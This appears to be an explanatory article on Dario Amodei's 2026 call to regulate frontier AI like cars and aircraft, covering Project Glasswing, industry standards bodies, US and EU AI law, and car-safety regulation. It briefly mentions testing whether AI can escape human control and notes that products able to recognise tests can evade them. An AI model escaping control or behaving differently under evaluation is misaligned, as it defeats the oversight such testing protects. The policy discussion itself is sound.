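# Dario Amodei's call for AI rules modeled on car and aviation regulation

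## What Amodei told the Financial Times in April 2026

In April 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the Financial Times that governments should look at regulating AI the way they regulate cars and airplanes. He said everybody accepts that both are enormously valuable, but that manufacturers have to build them with great care because a badly built one can kill. Other outlets, including some in Europe and Latin America, repeated the remark from 17 April.

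Amodei was joining a debate about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. When he spoke, no US federal law required a developer to pass a safety test before releasing one. Developers ran their own tests, wrote their own policies and decided for themselves whether to release a model, which gave them far more freedom than carmakers or aircraft manufacturers have.

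The fullest English account of the interview is by Lapshin and Kotova, two reporters at the financial news site Oninvest, but its quotations may not be Amodei's exact words. According to a note under the article, AI translated it and a human editor checked the result, so his English seems to have been translated into another language and back. For example, the "big blob of compute" he talks about in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"* appears on Oninvest as the "Big Computing Coma". The substance of the car remark is reliable enough, since an Italian headline of 18 April, preserved in Zazoom's *Dario Amodei Anthropic* (2026), has the same comparison, and Amodei repeated it in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on his own website. There he added drugs to the list and described all three technologies as "capable of killing large numbers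 of people if designed or operated poorly".

Amodei left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at the end of 2020, he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. He founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a stated public purpose. At the time of the interview, investors expected it to sell shares on the stock market. The Financial Times noted that Silicon Valley critics find Amodei's principles conveniently close to the company's commercial interests.

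### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, ten days before the remark reached the wider press, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not intend to release. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that a few weeks' work with the model had uncovered thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

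Anthropic described three of the flaws in detail. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for security that runs many firewalls, let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a video component used in many other programs. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the mistake. The model also chained together several weaknesses in the Linux kernel, the software at the core of most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. According to Anthropic, the model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering.

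A tool that finds such flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic therefore gave access only to members of a new program, Project Glasswing. The members were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix the flaws in their own systems before anyone else had a comparable model. Amodei told the Financial Times that it would be dangerous for any one company or country to control such technology, and said this was why Anthropic was working closely with others.

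Amodei suspected that Chinese developers and makers of open-source models, which anyone can download and run, would reproduce the abilities of Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, or between October 2026 and April 2027. Software flaws were being fixed slowly by comparison. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, published on 22 May 2026, that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over a thousand open-source projects itself. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious in those projects, and found that about 91% were real and 62% deserved the rating. By the time of the update, the volunteers and companies who maintain the open-source code had fixed 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow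 down.

Mythos Preview is a stronger argument for outside rules than most of the hypothetical dangers AI executives had warned about. Only Anthropic's own decision kept the model off the market, and a competitor with an equal model could decide differently. In the May update, Anthropic conceded that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. But the forecast also shows a limit to what US rules could do, since it is far from clear how the US would enforce a testing requirement on a Chinese developer who posts a model online for anyone to copy.

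Anthropic loosened the restriction in stages. It added about 150 more organizations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and in October it opened a later Mythos model to security professionals who pass its vetting.

### Mandatory tests and the Frontier Model Forum

Amodei next wanted a system of mandatory testing. He suggested that a third party could set the standards, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. The standards would resemble those for cars, where one can ask whether the vehicle has brakes, airbags and seat belts.

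In Lapshin and Kotova's account, Amodei does not say who would enforce the standards, what result would count as failing, or whether anybody could then stop the developer from releasing the model. These questions can't be settled from the comparison with cars and aircraft, because the two industries differ on these points. In the United States, a carmaker certifies its own vehicles and the authority checks afterwards, while an airliner's design needs official approval first. Amodei also does not say whether the body that sets the standards would run the tests. Anthropic's policy papers use the term "third-party testing", which means safety testing of a model by a body other than its developer. A company could meet a third party's standard without this, by doing all the testing itself.

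He also chose examples that are easy to inspect, such as seat belts. An AI model has no such fitted parts, and people discover its dangerous abilities only if they try hard enough to bring them out.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all companies that such standards would cover, founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. The Forum's *Membership* page also lists Amazon and Meta. Members fund it through fees, and each must commit to at least three years of financial support. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, works under a board of representatives from the member companies, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Anthropic's head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, is one of six board members listed in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), which puts operating revenue at $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. By comparison, Anthropic alone set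 aside up to $100 million in usage credits for Project Glasswing.

With that money the Forum brings the companies' experts together and publishes papers on good practice, such as how to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or how outside assessments should work. In March 2025 it got its members to sign an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and worrying new capabilities. It also manages what remains of a $12 million research fund. It does not lobby. Its mandate is to identify best practices and "support standards development", but not to issue binding standards, and it does not claim the power to penalize a member or examine an outsider's model. A company that wants to join has to show that its own safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, but the company still judges its own reviews. None of the Chinese developers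 Amodei expected to catch up is a member.

Amodei's example also fits poorly with what his company had written two years earlier. In *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), Anthropic argued for building testing capacity independent of large companies, partly to guard against regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain. It warned that industry-led consortia might favor approaches with high compliance costs, which large businesses can afford more easily than small ones. Rogelberg's *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (2026) recounts a November 2025 appearance on American television in which Amodei said that AI needed heavier regulation and that he was uneasy about company heads like himself deciding its future. If companies appoint the board of the body that sets standards, many of those decisions would stay with company heads. Still, one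 example in a newspaper interview is weak evidence of a settled plan, and the Glasswing announcement had suggested a broader independent body of private and public organizations, though only for work on cybersecurity.

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies planned to run it without government oversight and hoped to start by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body was tentatively named the "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" and modeled on FINRA, the organization through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would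 set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order to establish it failed to win enough support inside the administration. They had still announced nothing about enforcement, which Amodei had left open in April.

### Where the comparison came from

Amodei had already compared AI to cars and airplanes on 25 July 2023, when he testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that was looking for principles for regulating AI. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) asked the senators to think of the AI models of the near future as very useful machines that, like cars or airplanes, can be "lethal if designed badly or misused". He therefore argued that new models "should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests", both at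 regular checkpoints during training and before release.

Amodei's 2023 proposal was much more specific than what Lapshin and Kotova report from 2026. Several companies had just promised the White House some voluntary testing. Amodei wanted legislation to go further, with mandatory tests for all models and a standard that each must meet before deployment. The tests would focus first on national security risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and could also measure whether a system can escape human control. He proposed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency specializing in measurement, as the overseer. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

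Amodei also acknowledged to the senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, much less developed than the testing of airplanes and automobiles. It was hard to learn everything a system might do wrong without first releasing it widely, so he asked for public funding for research on measurement. Anthropic's March 2024 paper starts from the same difficulty. The company expected that the law would eventually require some form of third-party testing, as it does for food, medicine, automobiles and aerospace, but thought it too early to know which tests would work. It recommended trial runs, and later a quick automated screening of each large model, followed by a thorough expert examination of any model the screening flagged.

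That summer, these views were tested by California's SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an early version would have required developers to assess the risks of such a model, subject to outside auditing, before using or releasing it, and a new state office would have overseen the process. This was closer to Amodei's Senate proposal than any other option at the time. In a first letter, however, Anthropic offered support only if legislators replaced "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with a system of deterrence. Pre-harm enforcement lets the state act against a developer for poor precautions before anything has gone wrong, while deterrence lets developers choose their own precautions and holds them responsible if disaster follows. An aviation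 authority practices pre-harm enforcement when it refuses to approve an unsafe design, so on this point Anthropic was asking for weaker regulation than Amodei's comparison with aviation implies.

Legislators partly accommodated Anthropic by dropping the new office and narrowing the state's power to step in before harm occurs. The company had helped bring about these changes, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). On 21 August 2024, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that he was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

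Two months later, Amodei again called for compulsory tests. "I think we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory", he said at a government-hosted meeting in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024). Companies, including his own, had published safety policies, but nobody could verify that they followed them, and he doubted that public attention and pressure from their employees would be enough. He wanted the rules to stay flexible. *Mandatory testing of AI systems needed soon, Anthropic CEO says* (Miller, 2024) reports that he expected them to be needed within the next year or so.

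The laws that Anthropic later supported in 2025 contained no such tests. They were transparency laws, which require AI developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents but do not let anyone block a model. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, also wrote California's SB 53. The bill had passed the state senate 37 to 0 when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Anthropic backed another in Illinois, SB 315, in early 2026. Such disclosure required little change from Anthropic. In its comments on a report by Newsom's AI advisers, the company said that it already published its safety policy and test results, and that many other frontier companies had similar practices.

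In his June 2026 essay, Amodei explains why he supported transparency rules before stricter law. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Transparency would provide evidence, and stricter law could follow. Mythos Preview then convinced him that stricter law was needed. This is a reasonable defense of the 2025 laws, and the state of testing in 2023 and 2024 supports it. But it omits that Amodei had called for mandatory tests in July 2023 and again in November 2024, when by his own account the risks were still unclear.

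In April 2026, Amodei was therefore returning to an old position, but he could now point to a real AI model where he had once had only projections. He also suggested for the first time that an industry body might write the standards, a job he had proposed giving to a federal agency in 2023. By June he had moved back toward government regulation. In the essay, he proposes following the example of the Federal Aviation Administration and giving the government the power to block an AI model.

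## How the interview was reported in Europe and Latin America, and the AI law there

Two Italian news sites put the comparison with cars and airplanes in their headlines. Prima Online, which covers the media business, ran "Amodei to the FT: we need rules like those for cars and airplanes" on 17 April. Open.online followed on 18 April with a similar headline that also mentioned Amodei's warnings about jobs and cybersecurity. An aggregator page, Zazoom's *L'AI ha bisogno di regole come auto e aerei* (2026), preserves both.

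Open.online wrote that Amodei was once again calling for "regole più stringenti", or stricter rules. The phrase is the reporter's own summary. It suggests that rules already existed, which was true in Italy, where EU law applied, but much less so in the United States. Prima Online quoted him in Italian as saying that we should regulate AI as we regulate cars and airplanes. In Lapshin and Kotova's version, he says only that we should "look at" doing so. Both are translations, so the difference may come from the translators rather than Amodei.

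The Decoder, a German site that also publishes in English, led with Amodei's confidence that AI would keep improving as companies added computing power, then turned to his worries about jobs. It did not mention regulation.

Lapshin and Kotova's article for Oninvest contains other mistakes besides the "Big Computing Coma". They date America's Gilded Age, the boom after the Civil War, to the 1970s and 1980s, a century late. They also write that Mythos Preview found flaws in "all existing operating systems", but Anthropic claimed only that it had found them in every major one. Readers could easily miss this last mistake, which makes the model sound more powerful than Anthropic claimed.

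Neither The Decoder nor Oninvest quotes an outside expert or politician on the proposal. The only criticism in either article is what Oninvest repeats from the Financial Times. Critics in Silicon Valley point to Anthropic's commercial interests, and the newspaper itself remarks that competition between shareholder-owned companies will shape what they do, whatever Amodei's principles are. The articles show what a few editors found newsworthy in April, but little about how Europeans received the idea.

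Later coverage dealt with other statements. Die Zeit's *Anthropic-Chef* (2026), published on 11 June, is about the essay in which Amodei asked for governments to have the power to stop risky AI. CNN Chile's *CEO de Anthropic pide supervisión estatal de la IA* reports that he rejected a total ban but wanted independent evaluations and oversight by democratic governments. In Brazil, Folha de S.Paulo's *Executivo da Anthropic compara IA sem regras a carro de corrida* (2026), an AFP story published on 16 October, is about remarks made in Bangkok by Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder. Clark said that letting AI companies operate without strict laws was like leaving a race car loose on the streets at night with no brakes. He also complained that the toys he buys for his children are more heavily regulated than the AI he works on.

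### The EU's AI Act

Toys are a useful comparison in Europe because the EU built its AI Act on the same body of product-safety law that covers them. Legislators set out what a safe product must achieve, and standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer then checks the product, keeps a file of the evidence and attaches the CE mark, which declares that the product meets EU requirements. For many products, the manufacturer certifies this itself and the authorities check afterwards. An independent body must first examine riskier products, such as many medical devices.

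The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies this method to what it calls high-risk AI systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain products, and AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, school admissions or credit scoring. Most developers in the second group may assess their own systems. Cars and aircraft, Amodei's two examples, are largely outside the Act. The EU already had separate approval systems for them, so legislators kept those systems and required only that future AI rules made under them take the Act's safety requirements into account.

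General-purpose models fit this method badly, since a developer can't list everything that people will use one for. Legislators therefore gave them a separate chapter. Every developer that puts such a model on the EU market must, with some exceptions for open-source models, do the following:

- keep technical documentation of the model and its testing
- give information to companies that build products on it
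- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", those so capable or so widely used that they could do serious damage across the EU. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations, a cutoff known as a compute threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that the model is not dangerous enough to belong in the group. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as what it can do and how many people use it.

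The threshold is useful because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. As training methods improve, a model can reach a given ability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The Commission may change the threshold for this reason.

A developer whose model is in the group has four further duties. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, although developers had until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. EU law therefore already required developers to test their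 most capable models when Amodei asked for mandatory testing in April 2026.

The Act does not require pre-market approval, in which an authority must approve a general-purpose model before its release, and it sets no score that the model must reach in its tests. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the Commission can disagree later.

If the Commission does disagree, it can demand documents and evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, with access to the model and even its source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are close to the power authorities have to get cars already in use repaired or withdrawn. A recall would work well for a model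 that runs only on its developer's servers, but badly for one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The legislators set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. So at the time of the interview, the law required companies to test their models, but the Commission could not yet fine them for not doing so.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Under the proposal, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, the rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for sensitive uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposal did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

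National governments also have to appoint authorities to supervise many of the high-risk systems, and Italy was still working on this in July 2026. In a memorandum published by the Camera dei deputati (2026), the lower house of Italy's parliament, an academic criticized a draft decree on the powers of the country's two AI authorities. The academic argued that neither had the independence from the government that the AI Act requires, and that complicated procedures and inadequate funding could make them slow. The draft also stated that all this work would cost the state nothing. A weak national authority would do less damage in the case of general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises itself, but any regulator that Amodei's proposal relied on could have the same problem.

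### What Amodei's request would add in Europe

The AI Act gives little detail on how developers should test their models. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused and would have to show compliance another way.

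Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks and testing of each model with systemic risk, normally by the time they release it. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Anthropic had accepted this requirement for third-party testing nine months before the interview.

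So Amodei's April proposal would change less in Europe than in the United States. It would mainly add a list of required features, the AI equivalents of the brakes, airbags and seat belts he mentioned. The Act already allows for such a list, because European standards bodies can write standards for general-purpose models, and a developer that meets them is presumed to comply. Industry experts help write European standards, but the companies concerned do not own the standards bodies. If the Frontier Model Forum wrote the standards instead, those companies would own the body responsible for them.

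His June proposal would change more because it would let a government stop a model before release, whereas the Commission's powers mostly apply afterwards. In the essay, Amodei writes that measures such as transparency laws "have felt like all that was possible". That may have been true of American politics, but the EU had already passed a law in 2024 that required testing and let a regulator take a model off the market.

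### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, also sorts AI by risk. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023, and the Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024. It then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which set up a special committee in 2025 to examine it. If the deputies amend the bill, it has to return to the Senate before the president can sign it.

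The Senate's version bans some uses of AI outright and imposes extra duties on high-risk ones, including an assessment of their effects on people's rights. It gives people affected by high-risk systems the right to an explanation of a decision and to human review. The national data protection authority would coordinate the regulators. Companies that broke the law could be fined up to 50 million reais per violation or 2% of their revenue in Brazil, and the authorities could suspend an AI system.

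The bill also covers general-purpose systems with systemic risk. Before putting one on the market, developers would have to document their tests and the risks they could not remove. As in the EU, they would not need outside approval.

Amodei's April request would therefore add more to the Brazilian bill than to EU law. It would give the bill a common standard for the tests and perhaps an outside body to run them. His June proposal would be harder to adopt because the leading frontier developers are American and Chinese. A Brazilian regulator could keep a model off the local market but would have little influence over whether a company built it or released it elsewhere.

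## How cars are regulated

American safety law lets carmakers sell a new model without official approval, while Europe requires an authority to approve the design first. Regulating AI "like cars" could therefore mean either system. The EU's AI Act is closer to the American one, because it lets AI developers sell new models without official approval.

### Self-certification in the United States

The American system began with the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 9 September 1966. According to a guide by SBMTC, a technical council of school bus manufacturers, the act directed the Secretary of Transportation to issue federal safety standards, which manufacturers must meet and certify that they have met. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, the first of which date from January 1968.

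Each standard sets a minimum level of performance, and the manufacturer is largely free to decide how to reach it. The standards describe tests in detail, but NHTSA (2020) confirmed that these procedures govern the agency's own compliance testing. A manufacturer may check compliance with other tests or computer simulation, as long as it takes reasonable care. Under this system, called self-certification, the manufacturer then attaches a label to each car certifying that it meets the standards.

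NHTSA doesn't issue approvals, stickers or certificates, but since 1968 it has tested a sample of vehicles each year to see whether the manufacturers' declarations are true. In November 2024, for example, a laboratory in Buffalo, New York, ran a moving barrier into the driver's side of a 2025 Hyundai Elantra Hybrid at 53 km/h to check whether the car met the side-impact standard.

No set of standards can cover everything that might go wrong with a car, so manufacturers also have a general duty to keep their products free of safety defects. NHTSA explained this in a letter about seat covers sold separately from the car. No federal standard applied to them, so the seller had nothing to certify, but the duty to avoid defects still applied.

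NHTSA searches drivers' complaints and the data that manufacturers must report for signs of defects. If it sees a worrying pattern, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a longer engineering analysis and then to a request for a recall. If the company refuses, the agency can order a recall, and the company can challenge the order in court. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, without an order. The manufacturer has to notify the owners and repair the fault for free.

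This recall power already applies to some AI. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Avride's self-driving software, according to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Avride's cars had crashed in Texas while changing lanes, or because they responded badly to other vehicles or stationary objects. NHTSA could investigate even though the United States had no federal standard for how well such software must drive. A regulator with the same power over AI models could act on a danger before anyone had agreed on a test for it.

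A manufacturer needs permission in advance only if it wants to sell a car that doesn't meet the standards. Zoox, which builds robotaxis without manual controls, applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards. NHTSA generally has to find that an exemption serves the public interest and that the car is at least as safe as one that complies. The agency was still considering the application in mid-2026. So even in the American system, an unusual enough design can face something close to pre-market approval.

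State departments of motor vehicles, or DMVs, license drivers and register cars. They require people to pass a driving test before driving alone, but they have no say over the design of the car. The distinction between testing drivers and regulating car design became important in August 2026, when a dispute broke out over a "DMV for AI".

### What a car standard contains

Federal standards cover brakes, airbags and seat belts, the three examples Amodei gives. The brake standard limits a car's stopping distance. Belts and airbags come mainly under Standard No. 208, on protecting people in a crash. Some of its rules simply describe the equipment. The driver's belt, for instance, must fit everyone from a 102-pound woman to a 215-pound man and open at the push of a button.

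For airbags, the standard mostly specifies what may happen to a dummy. Its stated purpose, in NHTSA's *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (2016), is to reduce deaths and injuries through requirements on the "forces and accelerations measured on anthropomorphic dummies in test crashes". In one test, the car hits a rigid wall at up to 35 mph with belted dummies in the front seats. In another, the dummies wear no belts and the car hits the wall at 20 to 25 mph. For a dummy the size of an average man, the copy of the standard published by Code Publishing sets these limits, among others:

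| Part of the body | Limit |
|---|---|
| Head | a head injury score of 700 |
| Chest | 60 g, except for 3 milliseconds in total; compression of 63 mm |
| Neck | 4,170 newtons of tension; 4,000 newtons of compression |
| Upper legs | 2,250 pounds of force along each leg |

One g is the acceleration of gravity. The head score, called the head injury criterion or HIC, combines how sharply the head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts:

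HIC₁₅ = the maximum of (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1 / (t₂ − t₁)) × ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5

Here a(t) is the acceleration of the dummy's head in g, and the integral runs from time t₁ to time t₂, both in seconds. The expression in square brackets is the average acceleration between those two times. The formula raises this average to the power of 2.5 and multiplies the result by the length of the interval. A computer tries every interval of up to 15 milliseconds during the crash and keeps the highest value, which may not exceed 700.

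If the head undergoes a constant 60 g for 15 milliseconds, the score is 0.015 × 60^2.5, or about 418, and the car passes. At 80 g for the same duration, the score is 0.015 × 80^2.5, or about 859, and the car fails. Because of the exponent, raising the acceleration by a third more than doubles the score. The limit for a constant acceleration lasting 15 milliseconds is about 74 g. A shorter duration lowers the score, so 80 g for 10 milliseconds would score about 572 and pass.

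Cars can do much better than the limit. In December 2025, NHTSA had a 2026 Hyundai Palisade driven into a wall at 35 mph for its consumer safety ratings, which are separate from the compliance tests. The driver dummy scored 193 and the passenger dummy 338.

The frontal crash requirements were still in force in mid-2026. In June, NHTSA (2026) exempted cars certified to them from an older standard on steering columns, so it probably had no plans to drop them. In April, the agency had changed another part of Standard No. 208, giving manufacturers until September 2028 to install new seat belt reminders. According to Covington, manufacturers had complained that the original deadlines of 2026 and 2027 left too little time.

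A standard like this is possible because people agree that injuries such as skull fractures are harmful, a laboratory can repeat the test, and a number separates passing from failing. A manufacturer that doubts NHTSA's result can crash another car of the same model into the same kind of wall. It is less clear whether AI has comparable tests.

Even in cars, the numbers measure only part of the harm. The HIC is based on skull-fracture data from straight-line impacts, according to Mueller, MacAlister and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. Twisting can also injure the brain, so in 2012 the institute began recording a second, rotation-based measure in its own crash tests.

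Good standards also took a long time. Airbags became compulsory in all new American cars only in September 1997, 31 years after the safety act. By then it was clear that some airbags could injure or kill the people they were meant to protect. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) therefore required airbags that were less dangerous, particularly to small women and young children, and added more crash-test dummies and injury limits.

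Standards for car parts barely cover the software that controls them. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal or hand control in cars that no human will ever drive. These cars would still have to stop within the same distance as other cars. But the brake standard does not cover whether the car brakes when it should, which the agency called "an independent question" about the driving system, according to Covington. An AI standard would mostly deal with this kind of question. Two days before NHTSA's proposal, a United Nations body approved a global regulation for automated driving after five years of preparation. The United States, China and the EU voted for it, but the regulation would not apply to American cars unless NHTSA wrote its own rule.

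### Type approval in Europe

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a manufacturer needs approval, called type approval, for each new type of vehicle before selling it. The company applies to the approval authority of a member state and submits technical data and drawings. According to *Motor Vehicles*, by the consultancy Obelis, it must also declare that it has not applied elsewhere for the same vehicle and that no other authority has refused it. This stops a company from applying in one country after another until one approves the vehicle.

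The authority, or a laboratory it has appointed, then tests or inspects sample vehicles. If they meet the requirements, the authority issues a certificate valid throughout the EU. The manufacturer can then build any number of cars of that type, but must self-certify each one by supplying a document declaring that the car matches the approved design.

Approval before sale did not prevent Volkswagen's emissions scandal, one of the worst in the car industry. In 2015, US regulators revealed that the company had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. European authorities had approved these cars, and so had the US Environmental Protection Agency, because American law does require approval before sale for exhaust emissions. The scandal involved pollution rather than crashes, but any test that a product can recognize has the same weakness.

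The EU's 2018 law strengthened the checks on cars already on sale. The European Parliament's *Approval and market surveillance of motor vehicles and their trailers* (2018) describes it as a reform of both approval and surveillance after approval. The number of checks is still modest. Germany's authority planned to inspect 70 vehicles a year in the medium term and 200 in the long term, according to the German carmakers' association VDA. The law also provides for EU-wide recalls, so the European system has most of what the American one has, plus an approval stage before cars go on sale.

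People in the industry disagree about which system is stricter. The engineer Twohig (2025), in *Homologation*, compares self-certification to letting drivers judge whether they are sober enough to drive. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, argued in a submission to the Australian government that many carmakers find the American system harder to satisfy. Its position is in effect that a company that bears the responsibility will leave itself a large margin for error. This is partly self-interest, since the council's members benefit from not having to wait for approval. But the argument is plausible for cars, because recalling a popular model is very expensive and a manufacturer that fails a spot check can't blame the authority for having approved the design.

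### Whether the rules saved lives

The death rate on American roads has fallen by more than 80% since Congress passed the safety act, though safer cars are only one of the reasons. In 1966, about 5.5 people died for every 100 million vehicle miles traveled. In the first half of 2026, the figure was 1.02, with an estimated 16,750 deaths, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

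*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for NHTSA, estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Kahane started from the agency's earlier evaluations of individual technologies, which used crash data to compare vehicles built just before and just after a technology was introduced.

Suppose 1,000 drivers would die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology and no belts. Energy-absorbing steering columns would cut those deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Lap and shoulder belts would cut the remainder by 42%, to 510, and airbags by another 25.3%, to 381. Kahane made the estimate by running this calculation backwards. If the national register of fatal crashes contains 381 such deaths in modern cars, about 619 other drivers must have survived because of the technology.

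Kahane estimates that safety equipment saved 27,621 lives in 2012 alone. Seat belts account for 15,485 of them, frontal airbags for 2,930 and two improvements to brakes for 482. Federal standards are not responsible for the whole total, which includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers installed before the law required it and by some that the law never required. The number of lives saved each year more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, when states began requiring people to wear the seat belts that cars had had for years.

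Kahane also separates safer vehicles from everything else that changed, such as better roads, less drunk driving and faster emergency care. Between 1960 and 2012, the death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81%. Vehicle technology alone would have reduced it by 56%, and everything else by 57%. (The two reductions multiply, so together they leave 0.44 × 0.43, or about 19%, of the original rate.)

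The economist Sam Peltzman challenged this kind of reasoning in 1975, in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. He argued that people who feel safer drive more riskily. He used data from before the safety act to predict how many road deaths would have occurred without it, and found that actual deaths through 1972 were no lower than predicted. There was some sign that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and nonfatal accidents increased. If this was right, drivers had canceled out the benefit and shifted part of the danger onto others.

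Kahane's estimates can't refute Peltzman, because they assume that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars. But they suggest that Peltzman looked for an effect too early. Kahane estimated that safety technology prevented only about 5% of potential deaths among people in cars and light trucks in 1972, when many older vehicles were still on the road, compared with 56% in 2012. An effect as small as the one in 1972 is easy to miss in national statistics.

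Later economists mostly found that drivers' reactions cancel out only part of the benefit, if any of it. In 1984, Robert Crandall and John Graham found some evidence of riskier driving, but concluded that the protection from the equipment far outweighed it. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied US seat belt laws and found that belts reduced total deaths, including those of people outside the car. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers were more careless, but the benefit was smaller than NHTSA had assumed. The standards very probably saved a great many lives, but Kahane's total is less precise than it looks.

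### What "like cars" would mean for AI

Under the American version, a government agency would write performance standards for frontier models. Each developer would test its own model, or find another good reason to believe it complied, and release it without waiting for approval. The agency would test some models after release and investigate incidents. If it found a violation or a dangerous defect, it could make the developer fix or withdraw the model. This system wouldn't require third-party testing before release, so Amodei's 2023 proposal to the Senate already went further than the safety rules for American cars.

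The European version would satisfy that proposal, because a developer would need a certificate before releasing a model. The developer would submit the model and its documentation to an authority, which would test the model or appoint somebody to do so. The authority would also have to decide which changes to an approved model require a new approval. Carmakers and regulators in Germany were still working out how to handle software updates after the 2018 law took effect, according to VDA. AI developers change their products far more often than carmakers do.

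The EU's AI Act is, oddly, closer to the American system for cars than to the European one, but it has no equivalent of the 700 limit, which lets both sides know in advance what counts as failing.

Whether AI should be regulated like cars or like aircraft depends partly on how the harm would occur. A badly designed car usually kills a few people at a time, and each crash gives investigators evidence for a recall that protects everyone else. If an AI model helped someone carry out a major attack, much of the damage could come before the first investigation, which is a good reason to require approval in advance, as with aircraft. But approval helps only if the tests are good. With poor tests, an authority could delay harmless models and still approve a dangerous one, which people would then trust more because it was certified.

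## How aircraft are certified

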